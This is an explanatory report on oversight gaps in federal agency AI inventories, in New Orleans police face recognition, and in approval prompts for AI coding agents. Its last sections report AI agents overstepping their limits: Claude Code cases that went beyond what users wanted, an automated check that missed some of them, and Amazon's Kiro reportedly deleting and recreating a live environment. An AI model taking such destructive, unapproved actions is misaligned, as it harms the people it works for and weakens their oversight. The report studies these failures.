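Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. On OMB's inventory form, they report safeguards only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. When an agency reclassifies a system as not high-impact or moves it back to pilot, it may therefore leave the safeguard fields blank, even if it had filled them in before.

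### What agencies had done by early 2026

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, counted 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The number was up from 351 a year earlier, but the share was down from 16.5% under the Biden administration's categories. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies had presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then found that they were not.

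The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but found not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. For most of the 46, the department's reason was that the AI only supported a decision.

One of the 46 was Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), a Palantir tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to extract information from criminal records and warrants. The department argued that ELITE's outputs were "limited to normalized address data" and so were not a principal basis for any decision with a significant effect. That may be right if officers confirm each address some other way, but if they don't, a wrong address could send them to the wrong person's home.

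The Justice Department classed 36% of its AI uses as high-impact, a larger share than Homeland Security's 23%, but it had done little of the work required for those uses. Hansen reports that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment. Other parts of the department were also still working on their safeguards. This did not break the rule, because the deadline had not passed.

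At HHS, only two of nearly 450 AI uses were high-impact, and both were still in development. None of the four uses HHS had placed in the Biden administration's categories in 2024 was now high-impact.

### Mobile Fortify and the missed deadline

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE officers use to identify people. According to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, it sends photographs of faces, fingerprints and documents to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) systems, which look for a match. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the app's purpose as confirming identities in the field, where officers have limited information.

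ICE began using a facial recognition app in May 2025. The public learned of it in late June from the news site 404 Media, which had obtained an email telling officers to use the app on people they could not identify (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*).

The Department of Homeland Security classified Mobile Fortify as high-impact. In January 2026, after using it for about eight months, ICE had not finished the impact assessment or monitoring plans. ICE also had no fail-safe to limit serious harm and no way for people to appeal a match.

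By 3 April, ICE had to have these safeguards in place, hold a waiver or stop using the app. Homeland Security published no update that month. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services didn't either, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days because Congress had not funded it, which may explain some of the delay, although agencies had known the deadline for a year.

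The department did not post a new inventory until July. By then it had filled in most of the safeguard entries for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The inventory does not show whether the department finished the work on time and published late, or ran some systems for three months in breach of the rule.

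Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE was planning to give a face recognition app for checking immigration status to possibly more than a thousand agencies. OMB's memo binds federal agencies but not local police forces, so safeguards designed for ICE's officers may not apply to everyone who uses the app.

### Waivers and new labels around the deadline

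FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April deadline. Most did not mention waivers in their inventories, and a few mentioned them as an option but had not used them. The Energy Department had one waiver in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. According to the department's inventory, the chief AI officer waived the independent review and told OMB.

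However, the department had also classed this tool as not high-impact, so it did not need an independent review. The best-known waiver under M-25-21 therefore seems to have exempted the tool from a requirement that did not apply to it.

The Energy Department reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Neither change looks unreasonable, since office assistants and records systems seldom decide anyone's rights. But the timing suggests that the deadline prompted the agencies to review their classifications as well as their safeguards.

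Other agencies did more of what the memo intended. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back into development. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA gave a similar assurance, but its inventory showed that the monitoring plan for its only high-impact use was unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review.

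### Homeland Security's July changes

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) moved its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity system out of the high-impact category in the July inventory. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard entries it had made in January. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, told FedScoop that CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it".

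OMB's form did not require CBP to keep those entries, but the memo does require a public justification for the new category. Homeland Security gave one for another downgraded system, the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications. The department described it as an advanced search function that was not a principal basis for any decision. People may reasonably disagree, since the tool uses face recognition to detect fraud, but the justification lets them examine the department's reasoning.

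ICE moved its License Plate Capture and Analysis tool back to pilot status, also without giving a reason. The tool had been in operation since September 2025. All its safeguard entries were marked "in-progress" in January and were gone in July. The new label would be correct if ICE had cut the tool back to a small trial, but if officers were still using it as before, the agency had only removed the record that its safeguards were unfinished.

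Other changes brought stricter classification or more disclosure. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeal process as not applicable. ICE disclosed that an AI translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although its January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

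ICE also retired two high-impact systems. Hurricane Score, in use since 2019, rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. The other screened job applicants' CVs and lasted only a few months. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE in the way the agency intended. ICE may therefore have dropped it for practical reasons rather than because of OMB's rules.

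### Whether the new categories are correct

One argument for reclassification comes from the memo itself, in which Vought notes that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision, and asks agencies to keep safeguards proportionate to risk. Another is that a broad high-impact category could defeat its purpose, because staff who must write impact assessments for harmless software have less time to assess dangerous software.

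Agencies don't appear to have widely dropped the high-impact label either. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky under Biden, 85% kept a high-impact label under Trump. Agencies downgraded 32 and upgraded eight. Even at Homeland Security, 35 law enforcement uses were labeled high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

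A downgrade can also follow a real change in what a system does. In 2024, HHS had a tool that read reports about the safety of migrant children it had released from its care and recommended which reports to handle first. A very similar entry for 2025 lists only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If the department dropped the ranking, a lower category makes sense.

Critics object mainly to how agencies read "principal basis". The memo allows a use to be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", and refers to *a* principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. Yet agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying the AI was not the principal basis. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. An agent still decides what to do about each threat,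 but the software may determine which one the agent reads first.

The FBI's face searches show how differently agencies can apply the test. A search returns a ranked list of candidates, and FBI policy treats a match as an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. Under Homeland Security's usual reasoning, the search would be a supporting tool, but the FBI lists biometric matching among its high-impact uses.

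Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be "really hard to tell" whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision. Friedler would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test is easier to apply and would cover far more systems, including some that hardly matter.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI for evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review supplies the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been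 treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

This argument is coherent but depends on the official doing the review properly. If 400 people apply for a job and the official reads only the 20 applications the AI ranked highest, the official may judge those 20 independently, but the AI has in effect rejected the other 380. Physicians in the heart-sound study did not reliably overrule a failing AI, and staff shortages make careful review even less likely. In October, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

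The reasoning is also somewhat circular. An agency assumes that its staff review the AI's output carefully, and on that basis exempts the system from requirements to train those staff, monitor the results and offer appeals. But these practices are the most likely to reveal whether staff actually review the output carefully.

Reclassification is sometimes correct, but the published explanations are usually too short to show when. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that HHS's justifications were two sentences long. An agency could settle many of these disputes by recording how often officials depart from the AI's output. If they almost never do, the output is probably a principal basis for their decisions, regardless of how the agency classifies it in its inventory.

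### A broader waiver at Homeland Security

In September 2026, Homeland Security brought in a new directive on its own use of AI. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), the directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance of individuals.

Bowman objects that the officer could waive a ban without setting an expiry date, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, and without notifying Congress or the public. In 2011, the department normally limited waivers of its computer security rules to six months. A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", so it cannot override M-25-21. If the officer waives one of OMB's minimum practices, the yearly certification and public summary should still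 apply. Neither is required for waivers of the department's own bans, so those bans are easier to waive even though they are stricter than OMB's practices.

Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that a capable officer could justify almost any waiver. No report so far describes the department using the new power.

### What the small number of waivers means

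The scarcity of waivers does not prove that agencies complied. It may well reflect compliance at Veterans Affairs, which reported safeguards for every deployed high-impact use. Across the government, though, Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards. Much of that data predates the deadline, and a safeguard may exist even where information about it is missing, but agencies might still have needed waivers for many of these systems.

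Some of those agencies had options that took less work. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a senior official's personal decision and a yearly review, while a finding that a use is not high-impact requires a written notice and a short public explanation. An agency that wanted to avoid the work would choose the finding, but so would one that believed its system was low-risk, so the ratio of 110 findings to a handful of waivers is consistent with either motive. Other agencies used no formal route and published late.

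Some waivers may also be missing from the public record. Agencies with no waivers are supposed to say so, but most inventories do not mention waivers.

The figures suggest that waivers, for which OMB wrote its most careful conditions, have covered very few systems so far. An auditor who checked only waivers would miss most of the systems that run without the safeguards. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach. That could be an improvement if waivers replaced doubtful reclassifications, because an official would then have to defend each system's missing safeguard every year.

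## Police face recognition in New Orleans

From early 2023 until April 2025, some New Orleans police officers received live alerts on their phones when a private organisation's system recognised a wanted person's face on a street camera. A 2022 city ordinance had allowed police to use face recognition only under much tighter conditions. The city kept no count of how often officers used the system, whereas a federal agency that reclassifies an AI system still has to list it in an inventory.

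### What the ordinance allowed

The city council banned police face recognition in December 2020. A month earlier, the local news site The Lens had reported that officers were using it despite years of denials, as the site's *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* (2020) recounts. In July 2022, with homicides rising, the council partly lifted the ban, allowing police to use the technology to investigate 39 violent crimes, including murder, rape and stalking, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022).

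On 4 August, the council added safeguards. The draft ordinance would have required a judge to approve each search, but the criminal court's judges objected that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the council then dropped this requirement. The council still required the police to report every quarter how often they requested searches, with information about the suspects and any arrests.

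The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022), a manual chapter that took effect that October, contains the rules for officers. A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect had to complete a sworn form naming the crime and certifying that other reasonable ways of identifying the person had failed, except in an emergency. A supervisor had to approve each request, and the department's Intelligence Unit had to verify it. The detective had to record the request and its result in the case report. A match alone could not justify an arrest, and the manual banned using face recognition "as a surveillance tool".

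Trained examiners at a state-run centre in Baton Rouge ran the search. They compared the picture with a database and returned a match only if at least two of them agreed, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

Officers rarely used this route. They sent the centre only 19 requests in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA facial recognition back on table for New Orleans police*. Investigators complained that searches took too long and often found nobody. By May 2025, the department had reported to the council only one case in which a search helped lead to an arrest.

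### How officers came to receive live alerts

Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. Its network has about 5,000 cameras on bars, homes, churches and other buildings whose owners agree to host them. About 200 of them can recognise faces. The Post reports that Lagarde began adding these cameras in early 2023 using an $87,000 bequest, although he has told other reporters that live face recognition began in 2022.

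Lagarde drew up a watch list, partly from police mug shots. When the software matched a passer-by to someone on the list, it sent the person's name and location to an app that some officers had installed on their phones. The officers quickly looked the person up, went there and tried to make an arrest. New Orleans did not pay Project NOLA and had no contract with it, so the arrangement never came up for approval as a purchase.

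The two sides worked together closely in one 2024 case. A detective looking for a phone thief gave Lagarde stills from the city's own cameras. Lagarde searched old footage for the suspect's clothing, found a clearer picture of his face and used face recognition to get a possible name. The detective compared the suspect's appearance and tattoos with photos on social media and obtained an arrest warrant. Lagarde then added the man to the watch list, and a few days later a camera recognised him in the French Quarter. Police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty to theft. In their report, police credited Lagarde with helping to identify him but did not mention face recognition.

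Project NOLA claimed on Facebook that its face recognition cameras had played a role in at least 34 arrests. Nobody can verify the number, because neither the city nor Project NOLA has published a full list of the arrests. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, although the ordinance limited searches to violent crimes.

### The checks that did not happen

| Step in the 2022 rules | What happened with the live alerts |
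|---|---|
| A supervisor approves a sworn request for each search | The cameras searched constantly, so an alert needed no request |
| At least two trained examiners agree on a match | The software found the match, and officers did their own quick research |
| The Intelligence Unit keeps a record of requests and results | The city kept no count of alerts or of arrests that followed |
| The detective describes the search in the case report | Officers left it out of most of the reports that the Post could examine |
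| The department reports its searches to the council | None of the arrests appeared in those reports |

The manual has no separate rule about telling defendants, but it requires officers to attach the search form to the case report, where a defence lawyer could find it. There was no such form with Project NOLA, and Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, told the Post that a private group does not have to share information about its matches, even if a defendant needs it in court. A defendant who does not know about a match cannot argue that the software confused two people.

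Project NOLA's ownership of the cameras explains some of these gaps better than others. The state's examiners could not check a match that never reached them, and the Intelligence Unit could not log searches on a system it didn't run. But nothing prevented a detective from writing "face recognition alert" in a case report. If officers had done that, the department could have counted the cases and reported the number to the council.

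No published evidence shows that an alert led to the arrest of the wrong person in New Orleans, but outsiders cannot check without a list of cases. Elsewhere in the United States, The Post and others have found at least eight wrongful arrests that resulted from face recognition, so the examiners' review served a practical purpose.

### Whether the ordinance covered a private group's alerts

District Attorney Jason Williams compared Lagarde to a resident who looks out of her window and reports a crime. On this view, the police received tips from someone who used face recognition but did not use it themselves, and the ordinance does not stop them from taking tips from the public. A police spokesman said the department did not "own, rely on, manage, or condone" its officers' use of AI systems connected to the cameras.

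The comparison suits an unsolicited tip but fits the phone theft poorly, because the detective approached Lagarde and gave him the pictures. David Barnes, a police sergeant who oversees legal research, replied that the detective had wanted only videos of the suspect, not the suspect's location, and that Lagarde sometimes exaggerates his technology's role. Still, officers who install an app to receive alerts have requested those alerts in advance.

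The council's 2020 ban already covered data that others had obtained with face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition legislation rolls on in New Orleans and Oakland*. If the 2022 changes kept that wording, the district attorney's argument is hard to defend.

Lagarde says his system is more accountable than a government-run one because the people who host his cameras can unplug them if he abuses their trust. He also says he asks police for a case number with each face recognition request. He won't let New Orleans officers run their own searches, which he says protects people's privacy. This restriction is a safeguard, since it stops an officer from secretly looking up a former partner. But the hosts are a poor substitute for the council, because a bar owner can switch off one camera but does not decide who is on the watch list, and the people whose faces the camera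 scans have no say.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sees the tracking itself as the main danger. Nathan Freed Wessler, one of its lawyers, called the programme a "nightmare scenario" in which the government can follow anyone through the streets. Ryan Calo, a law professor, is more concerned about who does the tracking. In NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), he compares the arrangement to a "shell game" that could get around constitutional limits on police surveillance, because those limits apply to officials and not to private citizens.

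### A pause that left other routes open

The Post began requesting records about the alerts in February 2025. On 8 April, Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, emailed Lagarde that the automated alerts had to stay off until she was sure they complied with the law and the department's policies. She says she acted after one of her captains identified the alerts as a potential problem during a review. The Post published its investigation in May.

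The pause stopped the messages to officers' phones, but the cameras kept sending alerts to Project NOLA's staff, who passed suspects' locations to the police by phone, text and email. In December, Lagarde told NPR that he still sent the police "unsolicited" tips because he kept track of whom they were looking for. A person now sees the alerts before the police do, which may filter out some bad matches. But that person works for Project NOLA, and the change does not restore the sworn request, the state's examiners or the log.

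Emails that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests suggest that officers kept asking for help too. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, reports for the ACLU that officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects in November 2025, and that Lagarde told a detective that month that he had "reactivated your account". Stanley presumes the practice continued into 2026 but acknowledges he has no proof, because Wollenweber has received no records from after November.

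Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers. The department dismissed it, saying that sending photos to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition. The department's own manual undermines that reasoning. It covers "requests for use of or access to" the software as well as use, and requires all of them to go through the Intelligence Unit. If the officers wanted Lagarde to search for a face, they were making a request, even if the department doesn't call the search itself a use.

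Wollenweber also says that the department never ordered its officers to stop. If so, Kirkpatrick directed her pause at Lagarde, who does not work for her, rather than at her own officers. She could have ordered them to delete the app and report any tip that came from face recognition. That would have made someone in the department responsible for the workaround without requiring Project NOLA's cooperation.

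### What the city has done since

Kirkpatrick never opposed live face recognition. In June 2025, she asked the council for access to Project NOLA's alerts and told its members that "we have seen the benefit" of them, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. She would prefer the city to run its own system because, as she told NPR, "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise." Her critics at the ACLU want the police to stop using live face recognition altogether.

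Council members Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green proposed an ordinance to let police work with outside providers, subject to rules and reporting requirements. After several postponements, Thomas withdrew it in August 2025. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) quotes his mayoral campaign as saying the ordinance needed "further study on impacts". The campaign also mentioned a new state law on immigration enforcement. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that the plan for a city-run system stalled over a related fear that state or federal authorities might take it over. She thinks the city has "defaulted to a private model".

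The 2022 ordinance therefore remains in place, but there is no agreement on whether it covers Project NOLA. Kirkpatrick promised a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches were wrong. Neither NPR's report in December 2025 nor Stanley's in April 2026 mentions any findings from that review.

The courts have also not settled whether the alerts are legal. In June 2026, the local group Eye on Surveillance and several residents sued the City Council and a French Quarter development authority, but the suit is about open meetings, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Eye on Surveillance et al. v. New Orleans City Council et al*.

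In August 2026, the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Public reports should make omissions easier to spot, but the council's existing quarterly reports on face recognition failed because the police left out the searches that mattered most.

### Asking another police force to search

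Officers elsewhere have avoided local limits. The Post reported in 2024 that officers in Austin and San Francisco, where officials had banned face recognition, covertly asked officers in neighbouring towns to run searches for them. This may become easier as more forces get the technology. Anderson (2026) reports in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police can use a federal app.

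In both patterns, a city restricts its officers' use of face recognition, and the officers get results from someone the restriction doesn't cover, who may be breaking no rule. The officers receive a name or a location, which they can put in a case file without saying how it was found. To a supervisor reading the file, it would look like ordinary detective work.

New Orleans had partly anticipated the Austin and San Francisco workaround. Its 2022 manual requires officers to get the Intelligence Unit's approval before they ask "another jurisdiction, the State, or any federal agency" for a face recognition search, and requires the department to track every request. The list does not mention private organisations. An undated draft revision, the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would close this gap in the records by extending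 logging to searches through "any outside entity". It would also require a written agreement with anyone who runs those searches. However, the draft would legalise part of what the alerts did, because it would let officers use face recognition to locate people, for instance when they have an arrest warrant.

The draft's wording is better because it applies to the officer who asks, whoever owns the cameras. It would still rely on officers to log their requests, and a truly unsolicited tip might not count as a request. A log of every face recognition result that officers receive would cover those tips too. Outsiders could check such a log more easily against the records of a neighbouring police force, which has to answer public records requests, than against those of Project NOLA, which does not.

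## Approval prompts and standing permissions in AI coding tools

AI coding agents write and change software and run commands on the developer's computer. Most of these commands are harmless, but a wrong one can delete a database or publish a password. A developer may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions in a single day. Developers approve nearly all of them, and many have set their tools to stop showing approval prompts.

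### How an agent asks, and how users stop the questions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's AI coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asks for permission. The agent can read files freely, but before it changes a file or runs a command, it shows the user what it is about to do and waits for a yes or no. If a developer asks it to repair a failing test, it might request permission to edit the code, then to run the test, then to install a missing package. Each answer takes only a second or two but interrupts the developer's other work.

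Users can reduce these interruptions in three ways. When a prompt appears, they can tell the tool not to ask again about that kind of command. They can write an "allow-rule" in a settings file to approve a class of commands in advance. Or they can start a session with the prompts turned off. All three are standing permissions, but a user can grant them in seconds, without a second person's approval or a written reason. An allow-rule stays in the settings file until someone removes it.

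A narrow rule may be sensible, such as one that lets the agent format code without asking, which saves time and risks little. Rules are dangerous when they are so broad that the user can't know what they will permit. Another option is a sandbox, an isolated space from which the agent cannot reach anything important. Sandboxes are safer than turning off the prompts, but users have to configure them for each new task, and many tasks need network access, which breaks the isolation.

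### Nearly everything gets approved

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). They approve only 61% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself. If 97 requests in 100 were harmless and users refused the other three, they would be doing the job perfectly. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence, because the same people do push back when they have something worth reading. But plans also give them more to disagree with, since a safe plan may still not be what the developer wanted.

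Anthropic's explanation is "approval fatigue", meaning that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Developers describe something similar. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

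Developers who review code carefully also often approve agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% did so often. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly different from the 67% among everyone else. The careful reviewers may see commands as only steps towards the code. But a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code for a later review to find.

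Many users go further and grant standing permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had manually written an allow-rule for commands, and Anthropic says that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. If these are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

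Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who has approved forty requests may just be tired, which is when an offer never to ask again is most attractive. The researchers cite Yan's experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants who could set rules in advance set most of them to "ask me", but their rules stopped less unwanted behaviour than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. People explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far, which suggests that they wanted to be asked but often did not read the prompts carefully.

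### One dangerous command

Approval rates can't show how many dangerous commands people miss, because nobody knows how many there were. To measure this, Anthropic planted dangerous commands in a study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts.

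Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, in which a second AI model reviews an agent's actions before they happen. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and did equally well however long the session had lasted. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the check had let through, so allowing either one to stop a command would have raised the total to 943.

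Developers would probably do better on their own projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and people new to a project can't easily tell which commands are unusual for it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone who clicks through prompts in a practice environment may be reasonably judging that little is at stake.

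Other differences, however, suggest that working developers would be less careful than the testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and a working developer may face these prompts daily for months rather than for one session.

The setting is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it stayed the same throughout. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. The testers who got past 50 prompts may have been those who approved quickly from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop.

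Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, and the users had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and flagged sessions are not typical.

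So 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. There is much better evidence that prompts are a weak safeguard for people who see a lot of them, since the surveys, the flagged sessions and nurses' experience with frequent alarms are all consistent with the experiment. This also complicates the case against standing permissions. If people who approve prompts out of habit would catch only one dangerous command in seven, they lose much less protection by turning the prompts off than it seems, and far less than careful readers would.

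### Who oversees the automated check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Besides its safety argument, the company has a commercial interest in the change, because agents get more done when they don't stop for approval. It says business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

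In auto mode, routine actions go ahead without a prompt. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking for approval. While the mode is on, Anthropic also suspends the broadest allow-rules, in effect overriding standing permissions that users granted too freely. These rules apply again if the user switches to another mode.

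Auto mode could restore some human oversight. At Gusto, it blocks at least one action in about one session in ten, so engineers there should see far fewer questions, and those they do see are more likely to matter. Many experienced users want something like this. Of 21 surveyed for Shukla and colleagues' *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones, and two more preferred to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened.

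Individual users no longer make most of the decisions, though. Anthropic wrote the more than twenty default rules about what to block, and a customer's administrators can add rules or fix the permission mode for everybody. Humans still make these decisions, and they can test a rule on thousands of cases, which no individual user could do. But they set a general policy and don't see each command before it runs on someone's computer.

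In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent, sometimes because it treated approval of a similar earlier action as standing permission.

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. This leaves the hardest part to developers who no longer see routine prompts. They have to notice that a high-stakes change is coming and remember to start checking.

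People who stop approving an agent's actions in advance can make up for it by watching the agent or examining its work later. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent proceed automatically more often, but they also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. That looks like a change in how they supervise rather than a loss of interest. But interrupting works only while someone is there. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight and has people review the finished code in the morning. Code review won't reveal every action an agent took overnight, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited agents' actions.

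Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for oversight instead of leaving it to users, who then take the blame for failures that began elsewhere. Even a prompt that people seldom read may serve later as evidence that the user approved. Replacing the prompt with a check run by the builder partly shifts the work of oversight away from users, provided the builder also accepts responsibility for what the check misses.

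### The outage at Amazon

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, led to a public dispute over who was to blame. In mid-December 2025, a service that helps customers track their cloud spending stopped working in one region. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had caused the outage.

The agent was Kiro, which Amazon had released that July and was urging its engineers to use. In November, Amazon told them in an internal memo that it did not plan to support additional AI coding tools from other firms, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were closely tracking adoption.

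The Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, and a spokesperson gave more detail to The Stack, a technology news site.

| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | "User error", specifically a misconfigured role |
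| Permissions | The tool had the same permissions as the person operating it | The engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | Nobody else had to approve the change, though a second approval was normally required | Kiro requests authorisation by default |
| Scale | 13 hours, in a system that customers use | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other outages | At least one more, involving another Amazon coding tool | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

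The two accounts of the cause are mostly compatible. A role is a set of permissions attached to an engineer's account. If the role was broader than anyone expected, somebody had granted a standing permission and nobody had checked whether the engineer still needed all of it. Kiro could use any permission the engineer had. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon did not confirm or deny that the agent had deleted the environment.

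Amazon said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but not whether it did so on this occasion. Either the engineer approved a destructive change or somebody had configured Kiro not to ask. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that no one was reviewing its steps but doesn't establish whether it requested approval.

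The company also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", saying the same thing could happen with any tool or manual action. Excess permissions are dangerous whoever holds them, but an engineer fixing a small fault would seldom start by deleting the whole environment, and agents may be more likely to. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said in June 2026 that an agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and recreating it. The Next Web, a technology news site that reported the remark, does not connect it with the outage, but the remark makes "coincidence" harder to accept.

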